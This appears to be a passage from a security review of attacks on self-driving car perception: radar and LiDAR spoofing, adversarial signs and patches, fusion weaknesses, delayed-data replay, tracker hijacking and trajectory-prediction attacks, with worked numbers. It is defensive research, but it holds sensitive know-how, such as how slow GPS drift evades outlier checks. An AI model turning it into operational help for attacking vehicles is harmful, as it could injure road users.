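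Until recently, researchers had only added false objects, and nearly all assumed that the attacker already knew the radar's settings. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that works out the settings from a few frames of the radar's signal, then adds, hides or moves objects on the radar. In one test, a stationary radar was following a car as it drove away. The car was about 50 metres away when the attack began, and it vanished from the radar. In another test, both the attacker and the radar were in moving vehicles, and the radar showed the attacker's car approaching when it was pulling away.

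Nearby objects are harder to hide from radar because their echoes are stronger. An echo weakens with the fourth power of the object's distance, since the signal spreads out on the way there and again on the way back, while the attacker's signal travels only one way. In simulations with the attacker 75 metres away, the radar's detection rate dropped steeply for objects beyond about 25 metres, roughly where the attacker's signal became as strong as the echo.

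This evidence is weaker than that from the LiDAR tests. Hunt and colleagues built both the attacker's system and the target radar from laboratory radio equipment working at 1.5 GHz, while modern car radars use 76 to 81 GHz. The target radar could only separate objects at least about 6 metres apart, compared with as little as 4 centimetres for the best car radars. In the physical tests, 90% of false objects appeared within 9.7 metres of the intended distance, compared with 1.1 metres in simulations of car radars. The researchers analysed the target radar's data afterwards, so no vehicle could brake or swerve in response.

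Their method does not control the angle of a false object, so the object always appears in the attacker's direction. Randomising the radar's timing made false objects inaccurate, but broad interference still hid the real car. The researchers knew of no commercial car radar that used this kind of randomisation.

### Printed signs, light and sound against cameras

A printed pattern needs no electronics or aiming, but the attacker has to design it in advance, and its apparent size, angle and brightness change as the car approaches. Attackers therefore calculate patterns that work across many simulated views. Zhang and colleagues still consider these attacks difficult when the car is moving and the pattern is far away.

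Projected light can put a false image on a road or a vehicle and disappear seconds later. The image is harder to see in daylight, and Zhang and colleagues list darkness as a condition for one of these attacks. Infrared light is invisible to people, but many camera sensors register it, so it can create false objects or make a camera system misread a traffic signal. Sound at the right pitch can make the motion sensor in a camera's image stabiliser register shaking that isn't there. The stabiliser then corrects for the false movement and blurs the image, which can lead a detector to report objects that do not exist. Zhang and colleagues rate the attacker's control over the error as only medium.

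Printed signs are the only attack route with published results from production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some worked reliably against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that these systems commonly remember signs they have already detected.

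By contrast, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, report a 97% success rate against the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. They used an image generator to design patterns that look to people like graffiti or an advertising logo but that the car's system detects as a stop sign or a speed limit. This success rate is compatible with the earlier result because the attack creates a sign instead of hiding one. A car's memory should help this kind of attack, because a single false detection may be enough for the car to store a sign that was never there.

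The 97% refers only to the production cars' sign recognition, not to whether the cars braked. In a separate system-level evaluation, the false signs caused a needless emergency stop every time, while older attacks of the same kind never caused a stop.

A car's speed can help or hinder a printed attack. A car covers 40 metres in about 6 seconds at 15 mph and about 3 seconds at 30 mph, so a faster car has less time to detect a sign that the attacker wants to hide. But motion blur at higher speeds could spoil a finely detailed pattern.

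### Tests that are still missing

None of these experiments attacked a current production car while it was driving itself at road speed. The 2025 LiDAR study comes closest, but its fast car had a human driver and its self-driving vehicle never exceeded 15 km/h. Sato and colleagues think a crash at higher speed is very likely feasible. This inference is reasonable for a vehicle that relies on a single LiDAR without fingerprinting, because the slow test was in one respect harder for the attacker. A vehicle moving at 5 km/h can stop within a metre, so the attack had to hide the inflatable car almost until impact. At 60 km/h, an attack only has to last until the car is about 20 metres away, when it can no longer stop in time.

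The evidence that an attack would work is much weaker for a robotaxi, which may have several LiDARs as well as cameras and radar. Sato and colleagues, who informed companies that use LiDAR before publishing, acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. They tested only on a straight, flat road and knew the LiDAR's height in advance, because their device could aim from side to side but not up and down. On a hilly or winding road, the attacker would have to track the car in both directions, though cars tend to drive more slowly there. Rain and fog would weaken both the attacker's laser and the LiDAR's own pulses, and the road tests do not show which they would weaken more.

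## Does combining several sensors stop the error?

Combining sensors stops many errors that affect only one sensor, but it works much less well when that sensor is the one the system relies on most. In most of the camera-LiDAR systems that researchers have attacked, that sensor is the LiDAR. The outcome also depends on how the system combines its data. When attackers erased vehicles from the LiDAR data, one camera-LiDAR tracker lost very few of them, while another system drove into a parked car every time.

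### Where the sensor streams meet

A system can combine raw data, learned features or finished detections. Raw-data fusion uses the known positions and angles of the camera and LiDAR to match each LiDAR point to a camera pixel. It then adds the pixel's colour, or an image network's prediction of what the pixel shows, to the point. For example, a pedestrian 40 metres ahead appears as a small group of points labelled "probably a person", which a 3D detector then processes. If the LiDAR points disappear, the image information has nothing to attach to. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) calls this method early fusion and notes that it needs precise calibration.

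In feature fusion, one network processes the image and another the point cloud. Each produces a grid of numbers describing what is where, often laid out like a map seen from above, and a third network combines the grids. The system learns from its training data how much to rely on each sensor, rather than using weights set by hand. If both sensors nearly always worked in those data, the system had few examples from which to learn how to handle one of them being wrong.

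When a system fuses finished detections, each sensor has its own detector. The software projects the LiDAR's 3D box onto the image and measures how well it matches the camera's box, usually by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the result is above a set threshold, the software treats the two boxes as one object. Designers must also choose whether to keep a box with no match, which risks phantom objects, or discard it, which risks missing pedestrians.

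### How much each sensor counts

Suppose the camera and the LiDAR both detect the pedestrian but give different distances. The standard way to combine them is inverse-variance weighting, which gives more weight to the more precise sensor. If d₁ and d₂ are the LiDAR and camera distances, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their errors, the fused distance is

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂, where w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁.

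If both sensors are right on average and their errors are independent, no other weighted average has a smaller error variance.

If a LiDAR has a standard deviation σ₁ of 0.1 metres and a camera has a standard deviation σ₂ of 1 metre, then 1/σ₁² is 100 and 1/σ₂² is 1. The LiDAR's weight is therefore 100/101, or about 0.99, and the camera's is about 0.01. If an attacker shifts the LiDAR distance by 2 metres, fusion barely reduces the error, and the fused distance moves by 1.98 metres. The same shift in the camera distance moves it by only 0.02 metres.

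The formula also gives no warning when the sensors disagree. It calculates the uncertainty of the result from the two standard deviations alone, so the uncertainty is about 0.1 metres whether or not the distances match. A designer could add a check on the gap between the two distances, but the camera is too imprecise for a simple check to work well. With both sensors healthy, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1 metre and exceeds 2 metres nearly 5% of the time. At ten frames a second, an alarm set at 2 metres would go off about once every two seconds. Averaging the gap over many frames would help only if the camera's errors vary from frame to frame. If the camera consistently misjudges the distance of an unusual vehicle, the gap would remain after averaging and could be mistaken for an attack on the LiDAR.

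With equal weights, a 2-metre error in either sensor would move the result by only 1 metre, but the everyday error would rise from 0.1 metres to about 0.5. Engineers who tune a system for accuracy in normal driving therefore tend to make it depend on its best sensor.

### Sudden jumps and slow drift

A Kalman filter applies the same kind of weighting over time. Cars commonly use one to estimate their own position. At each step, the filter predicts the position from the previous estimate and the car's motion, then compares the prediction with a new reading.

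Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and a satellite reading has 0.4 metres. The gap between them should have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres. A common safeguard rejects any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction, in this case 1.5 metres. If a spoofed signal suddenly shows the car 5 metres to the left of its predicted position, the filter rejects the reading.

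When a reading passes the check, the filter moves its estimate a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the way towards the reading, where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the reading. Here K = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. If an attacker keeps each false reading 1 metre to the left of the current estimate, every reading passes and moves the estimate another 0.36 metres. After ten readings, the estimate is 3.6 metres off, about the width of a lane.

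A second sensor can prevent this drift. If the car also matches LiDAR scans to a map, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, each match removes 90% of the error. But suppose LiDAR matching fails for the first three false readings, perhaps on a road with few landmarks. The estimate is then 1.08 metres off. Because the filter rejects LiDAR readings more than 0.95 metres from its estimate, it rejects the correct position as an outlier when matching resumes. This example keeps P fixed. In practice, P would grow during the gap and the filter would accept a wider range of readings, so the attacker would probably need longer.

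Shen and colleagues attacked this kind of fusion in 2020. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack spoofs the satellite signal at moments when that signal can override more reliable sensors, causing enough drift to take a car off the road. Zhang and colleagues consider keeping up the deception the attacker's main difficulty. Satellite spoofing is often accurate only to within metres, so a spoofed reading can easily fall too far from the estimate and fail the check.

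False position data can also corrupt object detection. A spinning LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second to complete a scan, and the car moves during that time, so software uses the car's estimated motion to correct the point cloud. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that spoofs satellite positioning to distort this correction. They doubt it is practical, because the attacker would need the victim's LiDAR data to calculate the false positions.

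### False points that match the camera image

When Hallyburton and colleagues placed false LiDAR points without regard to the camera image, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion algorithms. They had more success placing the points along the line of sight to a real vehicle. They call this a frustum attack, after the frustum, the widening region of space behind a box in the image.

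The attacker needs to know roughly where the real vehicle is, but nothing about the car's software. The team simulated more than 75 million attack cases. Five of the eight vulnerable algorithms combined camera and LiDAR. The attack could create, hide or move vehicles in the car's perception. Some fusion designs allow only one 3D box for each camera box, so when the false vehicle takes the 3D box, the real one disappears.

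An image contains some information about distance, because nearer cars look bigger. If false points move a car from 40 metres to 35, its projected box grows by about 14% in width and height, and its IoU with the camera's box is still around 0.77. If they move it to 20 metres, the IoU falls to about 0.25. A strict IoU threshold would catch a large shift, but it would also reject real objects whenever one of the detectors drew an inaccurate box.

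Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* lists three specialised LiDAR defences that did not catch the attack. One looks for laser points that seem to pass through a solid object, and another examines the empty "shadow" an object should leave behind it in the point cloud.

A later paper, *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), considered a different kind of attacker, one who used malicious hardware or a compromised software update to control the LiDAR's data before it reached the car's computer. The attacker could change the distance of each point but not its direction. The researchers ran five attacks on 36 recorded scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and 135 from nuScenes. They counted how often each attack made a safe scene look dangerous.

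| Attack on the LiDAR data | LiDAR alone (KITTI / nuScenes) | Camera and LiDAR (KITTI / nuScenes) |
|---|---|---|
| False object added | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% |
| Real object moved along the line of sight | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% |
| Recent scans replayed in reverse | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% |

Adding a camera prevented many of the false alarms caused by invented objects but few of those caused by moved ones. The reverse replay attack, which plays an object's path backwards, needs no knowledge of the scene. On a fairly straight road, the reversed path crosses much of the same part of the image as the real one, so the camera boxes still partly match. On KITTI, fusion did worse than LiDAR alone against this attack, but only by about three scenes out of 36.

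The team then changed how the system combined the same two sensors. The new version also estimated distance from the camera image, tracked objects separately for each sensor and combined the tracks at the end. The share of scenes that falsely looked dangerous when an object moved fell to 0% on KITTI and 1% on nuScenes. So the weakness in the table comes from the fusion design as well as the sensors.

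However, this measure covers only false alarms. If a real car vanishes from the system's view, the scene looks safer, so the attack counts as harmless. Under the moved-object attack on KITTI, the redesigned system lost 0.41 more real objects per frame than without an attack, while ordinary fusion lost 0.28 more. The redesigned system treats disagreement between the sensors as a sign that an object is fake, so it sometimes rejects real objects.

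### When the LiDAR data lose a car

The same tests included an attack that replaced an object's LiDAR points with background. On KITTI, the attack made a LiDAR-only system lose an extra 0.49 objects per frame, while ordinary camera-LiDAR fusion lost only an extra 0.06. This is one of the clearest results in favour of fusion. Fusion probably did better because its tracker could keep following a known object using camera detections alone.

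Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025), in the conference poster *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*, found that adding a camera did not prevent simulated crashes in Autoware, the open-source driving system. In a simulator, they erased the LiDAR points of a parked car at the removal rates Sato's team had measured on moving vehicles. The simulated car hit the parked car in all five trials with LiDAR alone and in all five with a camera added. A different fusion detector gave the same result.

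Autoware's design explains why the camera did not help. The software first groups nearby LiDAR points into clusters and projects each cluster onto the image. It labels a cluster as an object only if the cluster overlaps sufficiently with a camera detection. The camera can therefore confirm or reject a LiDAR cluster but cannot add an object the LiDAR missed. The 3D detectors that run alongside this process also need LiDAR points, so without them even a perfect camera detection of the parked car never reaches the planner.

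Even if the true crash rate were only 60% or 70%, five crashes in five trials could happen fairly often, so the trials alone do not rule out a modest benefit from the camera. The design is stronger evidence than the number of crashes. It also shows that this kind of filter can reject an invented LiDAR object with no match in the image, because the object would fail the overlap test.

Hallyburton and colleagues also made Baidu's Apollo fail in a simulator by attacking only the LiDAR, even though the version they tested combines camera and LiDAR. A false object made the car brake hard unnecessarily, and a reverse replay made it hit a stopped car. These single cases show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

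### Attacks on the camera alone

The 2023 study also concluded that attacks on the camera alone have minimal effect on safety in systems like these. When the team added random errors with a standard deviation of 100 pixels to the positions of camera detections, the fusion tracker performed about as well as before. Random errors of just 0.5 metres in the LiDAR detections made its performance much worse. Without the camera, the tracker scored within 8.5% of its result with both sensors.

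This fits the weighting example, in which a 2-metre camera error moved the result by 2 centimetres. But random errors in finished detections are a milder test than an attack. An attacker would choose errors that all push in the same direction, and could target an earlier stage, as Cheng and colleagues did with their road patch. The 2023 study also examined trackers that mostly start from LiDAR detections, so camera errors had less chance to do damage.

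The weighting argument also covers only position. A LiDAR cannot read the colour of a traffic light, so it cannot correct a camera that gets the colour wrong. Many cars have cameras and radar but no LiDAR. In *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues blurred the camera images for five camera-radar algorithms, partly to imitate attacks on the image stabiliser. Performance fell consistently as the blur increased. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that the camera seems unimportant in some studies mainly because a LiDAR is present.

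### Old data with a new timestamp

Delaying one sensor stream can also disrupt fusion, because the system usually pairs camera images with LiDAR scans by timestamp. If an attacker gives an old scan a new timestamp, the system pairs it with the current image.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, call this attack DejaVu. They measured its effect in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false reports. When they delayed the LiDAR by one frame, one fusion model's score on KITTI fell from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Delaying the camera had almost no effect. A newer model, BEVFusion, was tested on nuScenes, where its score for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 with a delayed LiDAR and to 9.6 when both sensors were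 a frame behind.

These drops probably overstate the danger. KITTI's LiDAR completes about ten scans a second, and a car travelling at 30 mph covers 1.3 metres between scans, so the old scan puts a parked car 1.3 metres too far away. If the parked car is 4 metres long, the IoU between its old and new positions is about 0.5. KITTI usually requires 0.7 for cars, so a car detected 1.3 metres out of place counts as missed. That error could matter in an emergency stop, but it is much less serious than not detecting the car at all.

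Tracking depended more on the camera than on LiDAR, although LiDAR usually matters more. In the one tracking model the team tested, a three-frame camera delay reduced tracking accuracy by 73%. The team suggests that telling one car from another over time depends more on appearance, which images record in more detail, than on exact position. When both sensors were five frames late, accuracy fell by only 1.4% because the streams still matched, but a car using those data would react half a second late.

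Shahriar and colleagues also replayed old LiDAR scans to Autoware in a simulator. In one case the car didn't detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The replayed scans could also disturb the car's estimate of its own position, and in one run the car hit the kerb. But the simulated car's only camera was for traffic lights, so we can learn little from these crashes about whether a camera watching the road would have helped.

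The attack requires access to the car's internal network, through a maintenance port, a remote software flaw or a compromised supplier. The researchers did not test it on a real vehicle, where network delays vary and the timing would be harder to control.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

All these attacks leave at least one sensor with correct data, so a better fusion design could in principle prevent the harm. It could not do so if all the sensors were wrong in the same way.

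In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed a 3D-printed object to evade both camera and LiDAR. It succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, across several types of object and fusion algorithm. In simulation, a car running industry-grade driving software hit the object every time. The team also printed the object and recorded it with real sensors, but the collisions happened only in simulation. The object's shape affects both sensors at once, so the attacker does not have to aim or synchronise anything.

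*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on radar as well as camera and LiDAR. Drones carried two small objects near a target car, and each object combined features that interfere with all three sensors. The paper reports that the objects continuously hid the target from a Lincoln research car fitted with these sensors. The target counted as detected in a frame if any one sensor found it, so even a car that brakes whenever a single sensor reports an obstacle would have had no detection to act on. The tests measured detection and do not show how a self-driving car would have responded.

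The evidence for the reverse attack, in which several sensors report the same phantom, is much weaker. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan altered 400 KITTI scenes by pasting a car or pedestrian into the image and adding a matching cluster of LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The perception model reported the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5%). Khan did not carry out a physical attack, and the experiment assumes an attacker has already projected a convincing image and injected convincing LiDAR points in the same place within the same fraction of a second.

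Khan also did not test the attack with LiDAR points alone. Hallyburton and colleagues class the model's detector, PointPillars, as LiDAR-only. Khan describes a system that adds image information to the points before they reach this detector, but never tests whether that information made a difference. Realistic LiDAR points might have produced about the same 85.5% with no change to the image. To show that agreement between the sensors caused the false detection, Khan would need to show that the phantom succeeded less often when the image and the points disagreed.

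### How often researchers test attacks against fusion

Only four of the 59 published attacks counted by Zhang and colleagues have faced this obstacle. They add that, for many of the LiDAR attacks, the error can reach the planner only if the fusion relies mainly on LiDAR. An attack that removes a car from LiDAR data may fail if the system can act on the camera's detection of that car.

Khan, Islam and Hasan find a similar gap in a different set of 48 studies, only six of which examine attacks on the fusion stage itself. They also count 16 studies that propose fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. They conclude that attackers can now exploit the redundancy meant to make cars safe. Their supporting experiment is another simulation of combined camera and LiDAR spoofing, so it does not show that adding a sensor makes a car easier to attack.

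Zhang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which fusion makes systems more robust to attacks on one sensor. The results for invented and erased objects in *What Would Trojans Do?* are consistent with this, even though that study was designed to expose weaknesses in fusion. A success rate measured on one sensor is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a car with several. The difference depends on the attack. On nuScenes, a camera prevented most false alarms from invented objects but very few from moved ones. The difference also depends on the car's software, and the fusion tests on whole driving systems described here used the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware or unnamed industry-grade software in simulation. A commercial robotaxi may combine its sensors differently, for example by giving less weight to a stream that arrives late.

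## Do tracking, prediction and planning absorb the error?

Tracking absorbs most errors that last only a few frames, but not errors that persist. It can also make an error worse. An attacker who shifts an object's detected position, instead of just hiding it, may need only two or three frames to send the object's track in the wrong direction. Prediction and planning can then turn a small position error into an emergency stop. Nearly all the evidence comes from recorded data and simulators.

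### How a tracker filters detections

In each frame, a tracker estimates the position of every object it is following and matches these estimates to the new detections, usually by how much the boxes overlap. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two settings that control how the tracker handles errors. The hit count H is the number of consecutive frames in which the detector must find an object before the tracker creates a track. The reserved age R is the number of frames a track survives without a matching detection.

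Wang and colleagues report that Apollo creates a track after four consecutive detections (H = 4) and deletes it after six consecutive misses (R = 6). Autoware's settings are 3 and 5. Such settings remove much of the random error. If a detector reports a phantom in 5% of frames at random, the chance of a phantom in four given consecutive frames is about six in a million. If it misses a real pedestrian in 10% of frames at random, the chance of six misses in a row is one in a million. But if a sticker hides the pedestrian in every frame, Apollo deletes the track after six frames, and if a phantom appears in every frame, Apollo creates a track for it after four.

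Raising either setting has a drawback. A larger R preserves a pedestrian's track through a longer gap in detections, but it also preserves false tracks for longer. A larger H removes more phantoms, but it delays the response to a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

For a camera running at 30 frames a second, Jia and colleagues cite a recommended R of 60, meaning that the tracker deletes a track after 60 consecutive frames without a detection. An attack that only hides the object must then work for two full seconds, which they equate with a success rate of over 98%. If each frame were an independent chance, an attack that works in 98% of frames would succeed 60 times in a row only about 30% of the time. With Apollo's R of 6, an attack that works in 90% of frames would have a 53% chance of succeeding in any given six consecutive frames. The 98% figure therefore depends heavily on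 the tracker's settings.

### How many frames a car can lose

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) and its detector can first find a pedestrian 30 metres away. The system processes ten frames a second, starts braking 0.3 seconds after detecting the pedestrian, and brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 4.5 metres during the delay and another 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, 23.25 metres in all. That leaves a margin of 6.75 metres, and each lost frame uses up 1.5 metres of it.

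| Frames lost | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 m | Stops 6.75 m short |
| 4 | 19.5 m | Stops 0.75 m short |
| 5 | 18 m | Hits the pedestrian at 3 m/s |
| 10 | 10.5 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 10 m/s |

The impact speed is √(15² − 2 × 6 × d), where d is the distance left for braking. Losing ten frames instead of five more than triples the impact speed and gives the car 11 times as much kinetic energy at impact.

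The example assumes that the car loses the frames before it has a track. If the detector finds the pedestrian at 30 metres and the car starts to brake, a tracker with an R of 6 can carry the track through five misses in a row. Five misses can therefore cause a collision or have no effect, depending on when they happen. A sixth miss would delete the track, and with an H of 4 the tracker would need four more detections to restore it.

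### When hiding an object works

Timing also determined the outcome of Wang and colleagues' stop-sign tests, in which the published stickers failed at the distances where the car had to detect the sign in time to brake. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and one of the detectors still found its stickered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres from the sign.

The researchers redesigned the stickers for the distances that matter, from the farthest point at which the detector can find an unaltered sign to the point where even full braking is too late. They also trained the patterns on signs of the sizes a camera would record during a real approach. One attack's success rate within this range rose from 26.6% to 57.4%. The simulated car then ran the stop sign in 80% of trials at 30 mph and all trials at 35 mph, but in only 10% at 25 mph, even after the researchers adjusted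 the pattern further. A faster car has to start braking farther away, where the sign looks smaller and the stickers work better.

The result for the original stickers also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph with braking of 6 m/s², one of the original attacks never caused a violation. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it caused one in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The stickers may not account for all these violations. Gentle braking from 35 mph takes about 36 metres, and at 35 to 40 metres the detector found even the sign without stickers in only about a quarter of frames.

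Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors. Without any redesign, the shirt led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs, rising from 7% at 25 mph to 80% at 35 mph. With the redesign, the average was 82%. The tests did not compare these results with a plain shirt, and each combination of speed and detector had only ten runs. Still, the results show that not every published attack fails as the original stop-sign attacks did.

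The simulation may also make tracking look more effective than it is, because it dropped detections at random. On a real road, misses tend to cluster, which makes the tracker more likely to delete the track.

### Capturing a track

Jia and colleagues found an easier way to defeat a tracker and called it tracker hijacking. A patch on the back of a car makes the detector lose the car's real box and report a similar one slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the expected position enough to match the car's track, so the tracker gives the track a false sideways speed. When the attack stops, the track is too far from the real car for the two to match. The false track can continue for R frames, while the real car has no track until the detector has found it in H frames.

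A self-driving car may brake for a parked car whose tracked position moves into the road, or drive into the car ahead if that car's tracked position moves out of the lane.

In 20 recorded clips, hijacking took two to three frames on average and succeeded nearly every time when the attack lasted three frames. Attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless they lasted at least R frames. The researchers altered the video digitally and counted a success when the real car no longer matched any track, whether or not this would have caused a crash. With an H of 6 at 30 frames a second, the car ahead stays missing for only 0.2 seconds after the attack ends. The car in the braking example had 0.4 seconds to spare, so a collision would probably need a longer or repeated attack.

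Ma, Wang and colleagues (*ControlLoc*, 2024) retested the hijacking attack with Apollo's tracker. It succeeded only 24.8% of the time with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth. Their own version, which first calculates the best place on the car for the patch, succeeded in 98.1% of tests on recorded data. They also attached printed patches, 29 inches square, to the back of a real car and filmed it inside and on top of a parking structure. Their attack succeeded in 77.5% of these clips.

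They then used Apollo in a simulator to see how a car would respond. The attack caused a needless emergency stop in 91.3% of runs and a collision in 71.3%, while neither happened without the attack. Collisions were more common at 40 km/h (77.5%) than at 20 km/h (65%). The researchers fed Apollo false track positions based on their physical tests instead of showing the patch to the simulated camera, so the results show how its planner responds to a hijacked track but not how often a patch would hijack one on a moving car. The attacker must also know the detector's internal details, and the tests covered only cameras.

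### From a false position to a false forecast

Prediction extends an object's recent movement several seconds into the future, so a small error in the measured movement can grow. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied an attacker who drives along a carefully chosen path near a self-driving car. They altered recorded paths by at most 1 metre and kept speeds and accelerations within normal limits. In 62% of attacks, the forecast's average error was more than half a lane width.

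Sustaining the error for three seconds was harder than causing it in a single forecast, because one altered path had to mislead every forecast in that period. On the Apolloscape dataset, 53.6% of errors exceeded half a lane's width when the attack targeted one forecast, but only 22% did when it targeted all of them.

Smaller errors can still cause hard braking. In one example, the attacker's car was driving straight alongside the self-driving car. The attack shifted the predicted path of the attacker's car sideways by 1.27 metres on average, which is less than half a lane but enough to look like a lane change. Apollo's planning rules then required braking at 12 m/s², harder than most cars can brake. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

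Other attacks on prediction have similar effects. *DTP-Attack* (2026) reports that changes of less than 0.45 metres altered the predicted manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of attempts. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) made a simulated self-driving car leave the road or hit other vehicles. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024) found that a well-designed change to a predictor's input could make a vehicle stop suddenly from about 17.6 metres per second (39 mph). Such attacks would be harder to carry out on a road, because the attacker would have to follow a precise path while the other car's speed kept changing.

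Lou, Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) by placing pieces of cardboard around a parked car. The cardboard adds LiDAR points that shift or turn the car's detected box, so the predictor forecasts that the parked car will pull out. Cardboard in random positions also caused a wrong forecast in one trial, but it pointed away from the self-driving car and posed no threat.

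The attack's highest "collision rate" was 63%. This rate measures how often the forecast path crossed the self-driving car's planned path, not how often the cars would have crashed. In a separate test of 400 planned paths, more than half changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. The team also drove a test car past real cardboard and ran the driving software on the recorded data afterwards, so the test car did not react. With the parked car on the left, the attack succeeded in all five trials at 5 km/h and four of five at 10 km/h.

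Lou and colleagues focus the attack on one point along the road. Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* that a predictor can easily filter out an error in a single frame, so they choose cardboard positions that disturb several frames in a row. They report that the attack lost less than 25% of its effect under varied conditions. Their results make filtering a less reliable defence, although their main tests used recorded data.

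### Tracing an error through the whole system

The System Error Propagation Graph by Zhang and colleagues sets out the conditions an error must meet to affect the vehicle. Each node represents an attack, an error in one part of the system, or a physical result such as a collision, and the links specify the conditions under which one node leads to another. For example, a false LiDAR object becomes a false object in the fused scene only if LiDAR dominates the fusion. Most published attacks have not been tested against this condition.

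Each node also has attributes, including:

- Precision: how closely the attacker controls the error.
- Continuity: how reliably the error lasts from frame to frame. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames rates no higher than medium.
- Distance: how far from the vehicle the error appears. Hard braking and collisions require an error close enough to demand an immediate response.

Tracking fills gaps between detections, which can raise continuity from medium to high. Prediction can extend an object's path towards the vehicle, which can reduce the distance between them. An attack requires only medium continuity to target tracking but high continuity to target prediction.

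Zhang and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could make a self-driving car brake by adding a false car to its LiDAR data. The first is to place the false car just ahead, which the researchers consider impractical on many modern LiDARs because an object within 5 metres needs so many false points. The second is to create a moving false car farther away. If it is in the next lane and drifts towards the self-driving car's lane at 1 metre per second, the predictor may place it about 3 metres to the side three seconds later, mostly in the self-driving car's lane. The planner then brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

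Both conclusions need qualifying. At 15 metres per second, the car in the braking example needs 23 metres to stop, so a stationary false object 20 metres ahead would already require hard braking. Sato and colleagues created a false wall at that distance on an older LiDAR. The longer route may also be less practical, because false points on a LiDAR with timing randomisation typically land 1.5 metres or more from where the attacker wants them. A false car would therefore be hard to move smoothly from frame to frame.

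Zhang and colleagues conclude that wrong forecasts, misread signs and processing delays cause harm only in particular driving scenarios. For example, a wrongly forecast lane change affects the planner only if the forecast path crosses the car's own, as Lou and colleagues showed with randomly placed cardboard.

The graph can show where an error is likely to stop but gives no probabilities. In a pilot study, 15 security experts each reviewed a graph of an attack they had published or knew well. At least 90% rated their graph correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53% approved of how it represented uncertainty.

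### Three small experiments

Zhang and colleagues also tested three ways errors can spread, using recorded nuScenes data and a research system made up of a detector, a tracker and a predictor.

In the first test, a nearby car's label was changed to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and dropped the car's track. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the system had no forecast for the car. But the system still detected an object there, so a cautious planner could avoid it.

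The next test delayed the LiDAR data by one second, far longer than the one-frame delays in the DejaVu tests. The system put some objects in the wrong place and missed others, including a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The detector, BEVFusion, is particularly sensitive to LiDAR delays, so another model might do better.

The third test added an error of less than 1 metre to the self-driving car's estimate of its own position. The predictor then wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. A position error that changes over time can create false movement. If the error grows by half a metre in half a second, a parked car appears to move at 1 metre per second.

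The researchers put these errors directly into the data instead of attacking a sensor. They give examples but no success rates, and the test system had no planner or vehicle control. The experiments show that errors can spread in these ways, but not that they would cause a car to brake or crash.

### How Apollo's design blocks some attacks

A set of research models can behave differently from a complete driving system. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Apollo does use the type of neural predictor that earlier attacks fooled, but only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, its forecast relies mainly on the lanes. Apollo also smooths an object's path before prediction and may make no forecast if the object is moving too slowly. It would therefore make no forecast for the parked car in Lou and colleagues' attack, so the attack should fail.

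These safeguards do not stop every attack. The false lane change worked on Apollo 6.0 in simulation, with another car moving nearby. Apollo's tracker was the most robust of the four that Ma and colleagues tested, but their attack still succeeded 96.9% of the time.

### The harm from needless braking

A needless stop is often easier to cause than a collision. To cause a collision, an attacker usually has to hide an object until the car can no longer stop in time, whereas a false track can keep the car braking after the attack has ended. If the reserved age (R), the number of frames a tracker keeps a track without a matching detection, is 60, a false track can last two more seconds at 30 frames a second. In that time, a car braking at 6 m/s² would slow from 15 m/s to 3 m/s. A long reserved age protects against missed pedestrians but can prolong a needless stop.

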